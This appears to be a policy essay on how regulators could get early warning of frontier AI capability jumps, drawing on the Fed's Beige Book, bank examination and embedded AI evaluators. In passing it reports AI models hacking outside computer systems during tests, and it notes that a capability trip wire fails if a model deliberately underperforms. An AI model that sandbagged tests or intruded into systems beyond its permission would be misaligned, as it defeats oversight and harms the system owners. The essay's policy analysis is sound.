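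A company that has warned the government can also point to that warning if something later goes wrong, though it is unclear how much this would protect it. OpenAI itself says liability rules should not include "blanket safe harbors", and a record that a company knew about a danger could count against it in court. The protection may be mostly political, since officials who knew and did nothing would share the blame.

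### Reasons to exaggerate

The discussion so far has been about companies that want to seem less capable than they are, but companies often want to seem more capable, because investors, customers, job applicants and defence ministries are attracted to whoever is ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, launched a system that switches between publicly available models and said it could match Anthropic's Mythos. Sakana advertised the system as frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

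A developer may also exaggerate danger to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, or to persuade a government that its model is too important to restrict.

The cheap-talk example reverses if the company wants to seem 0.1 *more* capable than it is. The line then settles at 0.3 instead of 0.7. "Below 0.3" becomes the precise and credible answer, while "above 0.3" covers more than two thirds of the scale and so gives the regulator very little information.

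Mixed motives are harder for a regulator to deal with than a known bias. The regulator can correct for a company that always understates its models' capabilities, and it can learn from the company's silence if it knows which results the company would want to hide. But a company that wants a defence contract and also fears export controls has reasons both to overstate and to understate, so the regulator doesn't know which way its reports are biased or which results it would hide. One remedy is to compare what the company tells different audiences. If it tells investors that a model will transform scientific research but tells the regulator that the model is in line with the trend, an official should ask for the test results behind both statements.

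### What companies fear, and what the law protects

C includes more than delay. Companies also fear that information will leak to competitors, that talking about releases will break antitrust law, and that the government will use what they say against them.

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to postpone releases could look like one. A company that reports only to a government makes no agreement with its competitors, so the risk arises mainly when companies compare plans or when officials pass one company's plans to another. OpenAI asks for legal certainty that developers may share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents. One of Dean's examples shows how silence can prevent useful cooperation. Villagers catch food only if all of them hunt, and each alone knows how burdensome hunting would be for them. Nobody hunts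 if they can't talk, but if each first says yes or no, and they go only when everyone says yes, they hunt whenever it is worthwhile for all. Developers that would each hold back a model if the others did are in a similar position. A government could collect their answers separately, which would at least keep the companies from negotiating with one another.

US law protects trade secrets fairly well once an agency has them. Under the Freedom of Information Act anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, but the act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when the owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Test results for an undisclosed model would probably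 qualify. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, so a careful company would get one in writing.

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold the material but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act does, by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can go to prison for up to a year. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before releasing material the company has marked as confidential, so that it has time to object and, if necessary, sue. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, so an agency that breaks a promise of confidentiality may owe the company compensation.

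These rules will not stop a foreign spy, and an official who later takes a job at a rival will remember what she read. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no ground for withholding information from Congress. A more serious gap for companies is that the rules do much less to stop the government from using information than to keep it from the public and competitors. Bank examination has stronger secrecy rules. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a narrower precedent. It covers facts about the security of systems such as power grids that companies voluntarily submit in good faith, and it bars agencies and private litigants from using those submissions directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The act probably does not cover a report on what an AI model can do.

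### The FTC's demands

Two disputes in 2026 show that firms have reason to fear punishment for candour. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic amid scrutiny of security incidents that had not previously been public, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are legal orders to hand over evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make top executives testify.

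The government had reasons to demand the documents, though the demand isn't a finding that anyone broke the law. Unreleased models had hacked websites, which a public authority would normally investigate. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises its products as safe despite contrary evidence in its own records may be deceiving customers. The request for marketing materials fits that theory. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson and others in the administration have also said that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems.

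Even so, a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that detailed disclosures attract subpoenas. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced the week before that companies must notify the government of incidents immediately. A company that complies is reporting to a body led in part by the head of the agency investigating its competitors. A promise of leniency from the FTC also wouldn't bind other enforcers. On the day of the FTC's demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot.

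The FTC's action has opposing effects on the self-reporting condition. It raises C, because a disclosed incident can lead to a long and expensive investigation. It also raises p, because subpoenas and testimony under oath can uncover incidents that a company kept quiet about. Which effect is larger depends on whether the government is more lenient with companies that come forward than with those it catches. Curi mentions no such distinction. Kaplow and Shavell's analysis implies that without one, violators have little reason to confess. American law already makes this distinction in hit-and-run statutes, which generally make it a crime to leave an accident unreported, whatever the penalty for causing it.

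The case is only limited evidence about early warning. The FTC was investigating incidents and safeguards, and a confidential notice that a model had become much better at biology would not in itself suggest an unfair or deceptive practice. A report that covers both capabilities and incidents is riskier for the company, which is a reason to report them separately.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

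The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had more serious consequences but is weaker evidence that candour is dangerous. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company then sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

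The Pentagon issued its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk.

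The government's argument has some merit, because a military that builds a model into its systems has to worry about whether the supplier could change the model's behaviour or limit its use in a crisis. The worry is more concrete when the supplier has objected to some lawful uses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic objects to the ruling because it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also says the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On 13 October, it asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since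 2018.

Anthropic got into trouble with the Pentagon for refusing terms, not for warning it of a dangerous capability, so the case doesn't show that the government punishes companies for early reports. But developers may still conclude that the government asking for their private information is also a customer that can cut them off, and a $200 million contract matters far more to a company than a $1 million fine.

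After the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, Axios suggested that American companies might become wary of showing off their strongest systems. This was a journalist's guess about motives. OpenAI voluntarily gave notice about Astra two months later, but that is weak evidence against the guess, because a company that decided to say nothing would leave no public trace.

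## Surveying many contacts: the Federal Reserve's Beige Book

When a company keeps quiet, a regulator can still ask the people around it. The Federal Reserve (Fed) relies on its business contacts because official economic statistics can arrive weeks or months late. It has compiled their reports in the Beige Book for more than fifty years, long enough to test how early and reliable the warnings are.

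### How the Fed makes the Beige Book

The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, each with its own Reserve Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Beige Book Frequently Asked Questions*, each Bank gathers reports from its directors, interviews contacts and sends online questionnaires to businesses, community organisations and market experts. The Banks look for a varied group of contacts with accurate information rather than choosing them at random. Foster reports in *Content simple, but impact significant for Fed's Beige Book report* that there is no required number of sources. An official at the Minneapolis Fed told her he would accept fewer responses in exchange for better ones.

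According to the Boston Fed's *Understanding the Beige Book and its insights into the economy*, staff ask each business simple questions about recent changes in revenue, hiring, wages, costs and prices, the reasons for those changes, and what it expects next. Staff then describe the direction of each change since the last report and rate its size as "slight", "modest", "moderate" or "strong". Each Bank writes its own report, reviewers in Washington comment on the drafts, and the Banks take turns writing a national summary. Eight editions come out each year, each about two weeks before the committee that sets interest rates meets.

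This makes the published news fairly old. According to *美联储“褐皮书”* (Liu, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, the edition of 25 November 2026 covered 6 October to 16 November, and the next rate meeting was due to begin on 8 December. The contents were therefore 9 to 50 days old on publication and would be 22 to 63 days old when the committee met. Policymakers get fresher news. In a 2018 interview published by the Atlanta Fed, a staff member explained that staff meet the Bank's president just before the rate meeting to go over everything they have heard.

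A survey also covers only what its contacts can see. In Marketplace's *Fed's Beige Book in focus as conversation about diversity continues* (2020), the former Fed economist Andrew Levin complained that the Beige Book reflects the views of sellers rather than buyers. For example, the Beige Book reported that landlords were worried about missed rent, but not that a quarter of renting families feared they couldn't pay the next month's rent.

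### From the secret Red Book to the public Beige Book

Before 1970 the presidents of the Reserve Banks described conditions in their districts aloud at each meeting. Arthur Burns, who became the Fed's chairman that year, wanted written reports in advance. Staff prepared the first one for the meeting of 26 May 1970 (Fabry 2016, *What to Know About the History of the Fed's Beige Book*). It had a red cover and was confidential, but the Fed let the public inspect old Red Books after roughly five years, according to an internal Federal Reserve memo from about 1982.

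In 1983 Walter Fauntroy, who represented Washington, D.C. in Congress, pressed the Fed to be more open. Fabry writes that he asked for the Red Book, but Rolnick and Runkle (1999), in *The Federal Reserve's Beige Book*, write that he asked for the Fed's internal forecasts and that the Fed offered the Red Book instead. Either way, the Fed removed the names of businesses and individuals, changed the cover to beige and set the publication date two weeks before each meeting, so that readers would not think the document had much influence on policy.

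Rolnick and Runkle's study, done at the Minneapolis Fed, is the nearest thing to a test of whether contacts became less frank after the Beige Book was made public in 1983. Two economists there read 265 editions and scored the state of the economy in each national summary from −2 to +2. The scores predicted economic growth about as well after 1983 as before. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because contacts could have become more guarded on some subjects without making the summary a worse guide to growth. Mary Burke of the Boston Fed says that older reports included directors' opinions on economic policy, which she does not see in current ones.

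The Fed also removed the names when it began publishing the Beige Book, so the study suggests only that publication does little harm when readers can't tell who said what.

### How good the warnings are

Researchers now use a language model called FinBERT, trained on financial text, to turn the Beige Book into numbers. It labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral, and the sentiment index is

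(positive − negative) / (positive + negative)

A report with 10 positive and 30 negative sentences, for example, scores −0.5 on the index. Filippou, Garciga and colleagues at the Cleveland Fed calculated the index for 468 editions, from May 1970 to March 2024, in *Regional Economic Sentiment* (2024). The index was better at showing whether the economy was in recession at the time than at predicting one some months ahead.

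The Beige Book usually doesn't signal a recession before it begins, but it is still useful because the committee of economists that officially dates US recessions can take up to a year to announce one. *The Beige Book and the Business Cycle* (Gascon and Martorana, 2024) found that the text could typically be used to date turning points long before those announcements.

Because a model can fit past data well and still fail in use, *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment*, a November 2025 paper by Cleveland Fed researchers, tested forecasts from each new edition since the end of 1984, using only the editions available by then. The best version, a simple average of the twelve districts, had an AUC of 0.96, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen recession month as riskier than a randomly chosen month outside recession 96 percent of the time. Guessing would score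 0.5. The result is impressive, but it depends on only four recessions.

After 2021 the same model gave three false alarms, one in November 2022, one in October and November 2023, and one in April 2025. The last was obviously caused by President Trump's announcement of large new tariffs, after which sentiment dropped sharply in all twelve districts. The researchers attribute the first two to a growing gap between how contacts felt and how the economy was doing, which meant that contacts could be sincerely gloomy while the economy kept growing. Before 2021, growth and inflation helped explain the mood in the Beige Book. Afterwards neither did, and the estimated effect of interest rates was five times as large.

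A survey also has to add to what officials already know. *Do Anecdotes Matter?* (Du, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Board, examined Beige Book texts from 1970 to 2025 and ran its main regressions on 159 quarters from 1980 to 2019. Beige Book sentiment helped to identify recessions even after accounting for professional forecasts, the tone of the news and the gap between long- and short-term interest rates. It added much less to estimates of growth. When the researchers tested their models on the quarters since the start of 2020, including sentiment reduced the typical error by between 1 and 5 percent, and most of these gains could have been due to chance. Rolnick and Runkle's earlier Beige Book score explained about 30 percent of the variation in growth, while private forecasts explained about two thirds. Adding the score to the forecasts made no significant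 difference.

*The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions* (Burke and Nelson, 2025) combines the Beige Book's sentiment with financial indicators such as share prices. For recessions within the next three months, the combined model detected the one that began in 1990, which the financial indicators alone had missed. It also gave fewer false alarms, including in late 2022 and 2023. The Beige Book alone gave false alarms in those years, so a survey is probably better as a check on other evidence than as a trigger for action. The benefit was less clear over twelve months. The combined model gave fewer false alarms but was late to detect the severe recession that began in 2007, which the financial indicators alone predicted well in advance.

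The Boston and Cleveland researchers found the district reports more informative than the national summary. Burke and Nelson think this is because the summary has to leave out so much detail. Since 2021, the summary has also been more positive than the average district report. An agency running its own survey should therefore show decision-makers each group's answers along with any summary.

### Why contacts take part

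The Fed asks little of its contacts. The Minneapolis Fed's *What Is the Beige Book?* (2025) invites businesses to answer a two-minute survey four times a year, and the Bank expected more than 5,000 responses to its various surveys in 2025. In return, businesses get information about the regional economy and a chance to be heard by policymakers. Burke says some of Boston's contacts have taken part for as long as 20 years, which she attributes to confidentiality and to staff reporting accurately what they hear. Even so, response rates in three Atlanta Fed surveys were only between 30 and 46 percent in 2024.

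Contacts also have little reason to lie. The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so a furniture maker who wants cheaper loans gains almost nothing by exaggerating her troubles. She can be frank at almost no risk, because Fed rules forbid publishing anything that might identify her. Both B and C in the previous section's reporting condition are therefore close to zero.

The people who pass the information on may have a stronger interest in how it is used than the contacts who supply it. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Fed, told Foster that he used to wonder whether Reserve Bank presidents slanted their anecdotes to get the interest rate that suited their districts. He also said that when Congress considered limiting the Fed's powers around the 2008 financial crisis, the Fed got its business contacts to speak up for it. An AI agency might welcome such support, but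 it would find it harder to act against companies whose political support it needed.

Unlike the furniture maker, a frontier developer could have its own model delayed because of what it tells a regulator. It would also face no direct penalty for a misleading answer, and with so few companies in the survey, each answer would strongly affect the results.

### An AI version

An agency such as CAISI could ask four groups of people, each of which sees a different part of a model's life.

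| Who | What they see | A question to ask | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers at frontier developers | Training results and their own use of AI | How long are the tasks you give AI without checking its work partway, compared with last month? | They risk their jobs, or repeat the company's line |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Orders for computing power, often before training starts | Has a customer unexpectedly enlarged an order or asked for it sooner? | They don't see what the training produced |
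| Outside evaluators | Test results before release | Which results were better than you predicted before the test? | They see only the models they are given |
| Early customers | Performance on real work, shortly before general release | What can you hand over to AI now that you couldn't last month? | They hear late, and never see models kept for internal use |

Suppliers are less obvious contacts than researchers, but the Boston Fed got a useful warning from people in a similar position. Before the pandemic, its contacts in commercial property said that Boston might be building too much laboratory space. Only about 4 percent of it was empty at the time, but the contacts could see how much was under construction. Some of those buildings are now 30 percent empty. Burke adds that the contacts saw a risk and could have been wrong. A cloud company's report of an unusually large order would be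 a similar warning.

The survey would need different vocabulary from the Fed's, because "moderate growth" is hard to interpret when the length of tasks that models can complete has recently grown by about 22 percent a month. It could instead offer fixed answers, such as "no increase", "up to 50 percent longer", "50 to 100 percent longer" and "more than 100 percent longer". In a normal month, most people would choose one of the first two. If many chose the last, staff should start calling contacts.

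Asking contacts each month what they expect by the next survey would also help. Staff could then compare those predictions with the next month's answers, which tests surprise better than asking people afterwards whether they were surprised. Questions about what people have done or seen are safer than questions about mood, since the Beige Book's false alarms came when mood did not match activity.

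Eight surveys a year would be too few. A two-minute questionnaire every month, with a week to compile the answers, would give the agency news that was about three weeks old on average. Longer interviews could follow every quarter, and contacts should have a number to call between surveys. At the Atlanta Fed's response rates, an agency that wanted 100 answers a month would have to approach 220 to 330 people. It could find that many people with relevant knowledge if the survey included suppliers, evaluators and customers, but this would be hard if it covered only people who know the results of the latest training runs.

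The agency would also have to decide how to reach employees. If the company nominates them, they will probably know what it wants them to say. If the agency approaches them directly, they may break their contracts by answering, and how safe they are depends on how well the law protects employees who speak. The Fed seldom has this problem because many of its contacts run the businesses they talk about.

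### The anonymity problem

Suppose the agency publishes this sentence: "One contact said that a training run completed this month had gone much better than expected." Readers might be able to work out who the unnamed contact is, because few people could have said this.

Assume there are five leading companies and that each has a one-in-four chance of finishing a large training run in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one finishes is

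1 − (3/4)^5 ≈ 76%

and the chance that exactly one does is

5 × (1/4) × (3/4)^4 ≈ 40%

So in about half the months when somebody could truthfully make the remark (40 out of 76), only one company would fit it. Rivals and suppliers who had heard which company finished a run that month would know whose result they were reading. If there were 500 such companies, about 125 would finish a run each month, and the remark would reveal almost nothing about which one it described.

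The company knows when its own runs finish, so it doesn't need rumours. It may also know that only a few dozen staff had seen the result, and it can start looking for the one who talked.

A published average can also reveal a company's confidential figure. Suppose five companies tell the agency what share of their research computing goes to experiments designed by AI, and the agency publishes the average, 40 percent. Three of them have made their figures public, at 35, 35 and 40 percent. The fourth knows that its own figure is 30 percent. Since the five figures must add up to 200, the fourth company can work out that the fifth's is 60 percent.

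One common safeguard is to publish a finding only if at least three companies report it. This would protect contacts but also suppress the most important warnings, because a capability jump usually appears at one company first.

Another is a method that statisticians use for embarrassing questions. Each person tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but the agency can estimate the true share of "yes" answers, π, from the share it observes, λ:

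π = 2λ − ½

The method's estimates are very noisy. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 18 with 100. If five people out of 100 know of a breakthrough, their answers will be indistinguishable from noise. The method could measure a widespread change, such as how many engineers have stopped writing code themselves, but it couldn't reliably detect a secret known to a few.

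The better solution is to follow the Red Book's approach. Officials would get the full answers in confidence. The public would get a much vaguer summary perhaps six months later, when most of the models were already on sale. The summary would be useless as a warning, but it would let outsiders check whether the survey had been any good.

Confidentiality doesn't completely protect a source if the agency acts on what she said. If an official asks one company about a training run it has kept secret, the company will realise that somebody talked. The agency can reduce this risk by asking all five companies the same question at once, preferably during a routine monthly call.

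### What the survey would catch and what it would miss

An AI survey would be best at detecting changes that many people notice at about the same time. For example, engineers at several companies might start giving AI much longer tasks, or evaluators might find that their tests had suddenly become too easy. A survey could also show how quickly a new ability was spreading, and the Beige Book already provides some evidence of this. Ehsan (2026), in *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs*, reports that the October 2026 edition found effects on jobs in five of the twelve districts, though the models responsible were already in wide use by then.

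Respondents would sometimes all make the same mistake. People in AI read the same news and talk to one another, so an impressive launch by one company could lead staff at all the others to report that progress was speeding up. Fifty such answers would contain little more information than one. Something similar happened in the April 2025 false alarm, when all twelve districts were reacting to the same announcement. An agency would also need a long time to learn how far to trust its survey, because jumps are rare and it would not have decades of past editions to check against events.

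A survey would have the most trouble detecting a jump at a single secretive company. Anthropic's Model 2 had no outside customers, so a survey could have detected it only through Anthropic's staff, its suppliers or any evaluators with access. A survey might give an agency a reason to ask Anthropic about such a model, but the agency would need test results or access to the model to learn its capabilities.

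## Standing confidential supervision: bank examiners

Answering a survey is voluntary, but a bank that refuses to show examiners its records breaks the law. Bank examiners are the best-developed example of regulators who work inside private companies and learn confidential information early, and AI companies have begun to cite them as a precedent.

### How examiners work

Three federal agencies examine American banks: the Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. By statute, an examiner may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Most banks get a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. The largest have a dedicated team of examiners all year, who read the board's papers and talk regularly to the heads of lending, trading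 and risk management.

Under the CAMELS system, examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it can raise cash quickly) and sensitivity to market risk. Only the bank's directors and senior managers learn the ratings, but a poor one raises the price of deposit insurance and can stop the bank from buying competitors.

When examiners find a weakness, they write to the bank and ask it to fix the problem by a set date. Such a finding is formally called a "matter requiring attention", and the Fed has a more urgent version. A bank that doesn't comply may have to sign a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding. The next steps are public orders, the removal of executives and fines that can exceed $2 million a day. Obstructing an examination is punishable by up to five years in prison. Examiners rarely go that far, but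 banks that receive a letter know they could.

### What the law keeps secret

Ratings, letters and examination reports are confidential supervisory information, the legal term for information exchanged between a bank and its examiners. The agency owns them, including the copies in the bank's files. The bank may not show its rating to an investor, even to disprove a rumour.

The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for this material, Exemption 8. It is broader than the Exemption 4 protection that an AI company would rely on, because the agency doesn't have to show that the information is commercially sensitive. If someone suing a bank asks for the papers, the agency can invoke the bank examination privilege. Courts created this privilege because they thought supervision depended on frank, informal exchanges, which would stop if either side expected them to come out in court.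 Another law lets a bank give examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from everyone else.

The privilege protects examiners' opinions better than facts, and a judge can override it. None of these rules stops an agency from punishing a bank for what its examiners learn. They keep that information from the public, competitors and private litigants, so a bank that admits a problem risks a penalty from its supervisor but usually not publicity.

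### What examiners know, and for how long

Confidential access is of little use if examiners learn only what investors already know. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000), in *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance*, tested this by comparing the government's confidential assessments of large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with stock and bond market indicators. They found that supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other forecast changes in a bank's condition. Supervisors' assessments had little connection with stock market indicators.

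Supervisors generally predicted future performance less accurately than either market, except when their assessment came from a recent on-site inspection. Berger and colleagues think differing incentives may explain part of this. Shareholders gain from a bank's growth, whereas supervisors, like bondholders, mostly worry about failure. Predicting changes in performance is therefore a somewhat unfair test of supervisors, but the exception for recent inspections suggests that they learn something inside the bank and that this information becomes outdated.

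Other research supports both points. DeYoung, Flannery, Lang and Sorescu found in the late 1990s that examinations uncovered information that investors valued but discovered only later. Elmer and Fissel, however, found in 2001 that stock returns could help forecast bank failures. *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?*, a San Francisco Fed article, warns that a bank's condition can deteriorate rapidly and that assessments from infrequent examinations soon become outdated. Cole and Gunther found in 1995 that once a rating was more than two quarters old, a statistical model using public accounts usually predicted bank failures better than the rating did.

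Six months is a much longer time in AI than in banking. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every three and a half months, it more than triples in six. An annual examination of a frontier developer would be out of date for most of the year, so only a team that was resident or visited every few weeks would be worth having. But an AI examiner would have less competition from markets as a source of information, because no market sets a price on an undisclosed model.

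Confidential supervisory information also leaks a little. Event studies by Berger and Davies in 1998 and by Krainer and Lopez in 2001 found that bank share prices responded to changes in confidential supervisory ratings. Investors may have heard about the ratings or noticed the bank changing its behaviour. Similarly, if a frontier developer suddenly delayed a launch after a visit from examiners, outsiders could infer something about what the examiners had found.

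### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups in California. Its parent company's assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the insured limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

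Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) announced the results of a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The review covers 2017 to 8 March 2023 and shows that examiners had known about many of the weaknesses for over a year.

| Date | What the examiners did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Sent six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent |
| May 2022 | Sent three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
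| August 2022 | Downgraded the ratings for management and governance, and began work on a memorandum of understanding |
| November 2022 | Sent a finding on the bank's models of interest-rate risk, and planned another downgrade |
| March 2023 | Had neither the memorandum nor the downgrade ready when the bank failed |

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors issued the first findings on liquidity 16 months before the run, so they had detected problems early.

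The Federal Reserve concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the vulnerabilities they identified. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed shortcomings in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they made no formal finding until November 2022. They also continued to rate its liquidity satisfactory after sending it six findings about liquidity. In early 2021 the bank's growth moved it from the Fed's regional team to its large-bank team, which needed time to get to know it.

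When SVB's interest-rate models and liquidity tests gave bad results, its managers adopted more favourable assumptions instead of reducing the risk. An examiner who could see both the old and new results would notice if a frontier developer switched benchmarks because the old ones gave bad results.

The review's remaining explanation is the most disputed. According to Barr, a shift in the stance of supervisory policy had made supervision less effective, and staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* calls these conclusions the review's most interesting but also its most nebulous. A stance is hard to measure, and Barr was describing the influence of his predecessors. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* objects that Barr blamed the 2018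 loosening of rules for midsize banks instead of inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. Both explanations could be true, since rising rates caused the losses but examiners were supposed to make sure that a bank could survive them.

### The argument over secrecy

Supporters of secrecy argue that it makes banks candid and prevents panic. If the public had learned in August 2022 that SVB's management rating had fallen, the run might have started then. Examiners can demand any document they want, which weakens the argument about candour. But they have to know what to ask for, and a bank is more likely to volunteer other information if it expects its answers to stay private.

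Critics answer that outsiders can't tell whether a quiet supervisor is patient or negligent. SVB's depositors could read the 31 findings only after the bank had failed, when the Fed released its report with what Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* describes as a trove of confidential supervisory information.

Secrecy can also hide capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia professor, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He reported in 2009 that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Resident teams are especially vulnerable to capture because they see the bank's staff every day and may hope to work there. The agencies try to limit this by rotating lead examiners, and the law requires senior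 examiners to wait a year after leaving their agency before joining a bank they supervised.

Another remedy is to give examiners less discretion. *Financial Market Signals and Banking Supervision* cites a proposal by Evanoff and Wall to use market signals as trip wires that force supervisors to act when they might prefer to wait. American law has had trip wires based on capital since 1991, but SVB counted as well capitalised until it failed because it did not have to deduct the losses on many of its bonds from its capital. In AI, an agreed test score could start a deadline for officials to respond, but this trip wire would fail if a model deliberately underperformed on the test.

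The law also requires an inspector general to investigate any bank failure that costs the insurance fund a large amount. An AI agency could have a similar duty to explain, after a release, what its examiners knew beforehand and when they knew it. The report would come too late to help with that model, but knowing that one would be required would make it harder to ignore a warning.

### Lighter supervision in 2025 and 2026

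American bank supervision has since moved away from the approach that Barr's review recommended. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed to limit matters requiring attention mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. In November the Fed told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on process and paperwork. It also planned to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. From January 2026 the OCC dropped community bank examination requirements that were not set by law.

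The Fed also changed its ratings for large holding companies, which it grades on capital, liquidity and governance. A company with one grade of "deficient-1" can now count as well managed. SVB's parent had one such grade, for governance, in August 2022.

Supporters of the changes can also cite SVB, where examiners issued 31 findings, many about committees, plans and procedures, while an obvious risk grew in the bond portfolio. A shorter list might have drawn attention to that risk. But weak risk management was the earliest sign of trouble at SVB, and examiners who must first show likely financial harm will often have to wait until the harm is close. An AI regulator would also have to choose between acting early on weak risk management and waiting for firm evidence of likely harm, and it would have less time to wait.

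### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a version of resident examination for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, immediately committed Anthropic to the idea and asked governments to require it of competitors. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included it among five principles for federal legislation.

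The first team consisted of six METR employees working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company invited them because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors. The update also says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. It can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI began its own embedded assessments in November.

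*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The post also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. These are fair objections to calling METR a bank examiner, but they are weaker objections to its value as a source of information. Anthropic made its promise publicly, so removing the evaluators would itself be a warning.

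Preparing material for outside evaluators has already led Anthropic to discover an incident it did not know about. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into outsiders' computer systems during tests, and it found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Bank examinations probably have a similar effect, since banks have to look through their own files to prepare for them.

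A government could station its own staff at the companies instead. IFP wants CAISI to advise frontier companies directly, which is less than stationing staff there. Resident teams would not be expensive. Six people at each of six companies, at an invented figure of $500,000 per person per year, would cost $18 million a year, about a fifth of the annual budget that IFP proposes for CAISI. The harder part might be finding 36 people with the necessary skills.

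Examiners may also lack independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, which appears to have been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could get a warning to people with power sooner, but it could also teach examiners which findings their superiors would rather not receive, which is roughly what Barr thought had happened to the Fed's staff.

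### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
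- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

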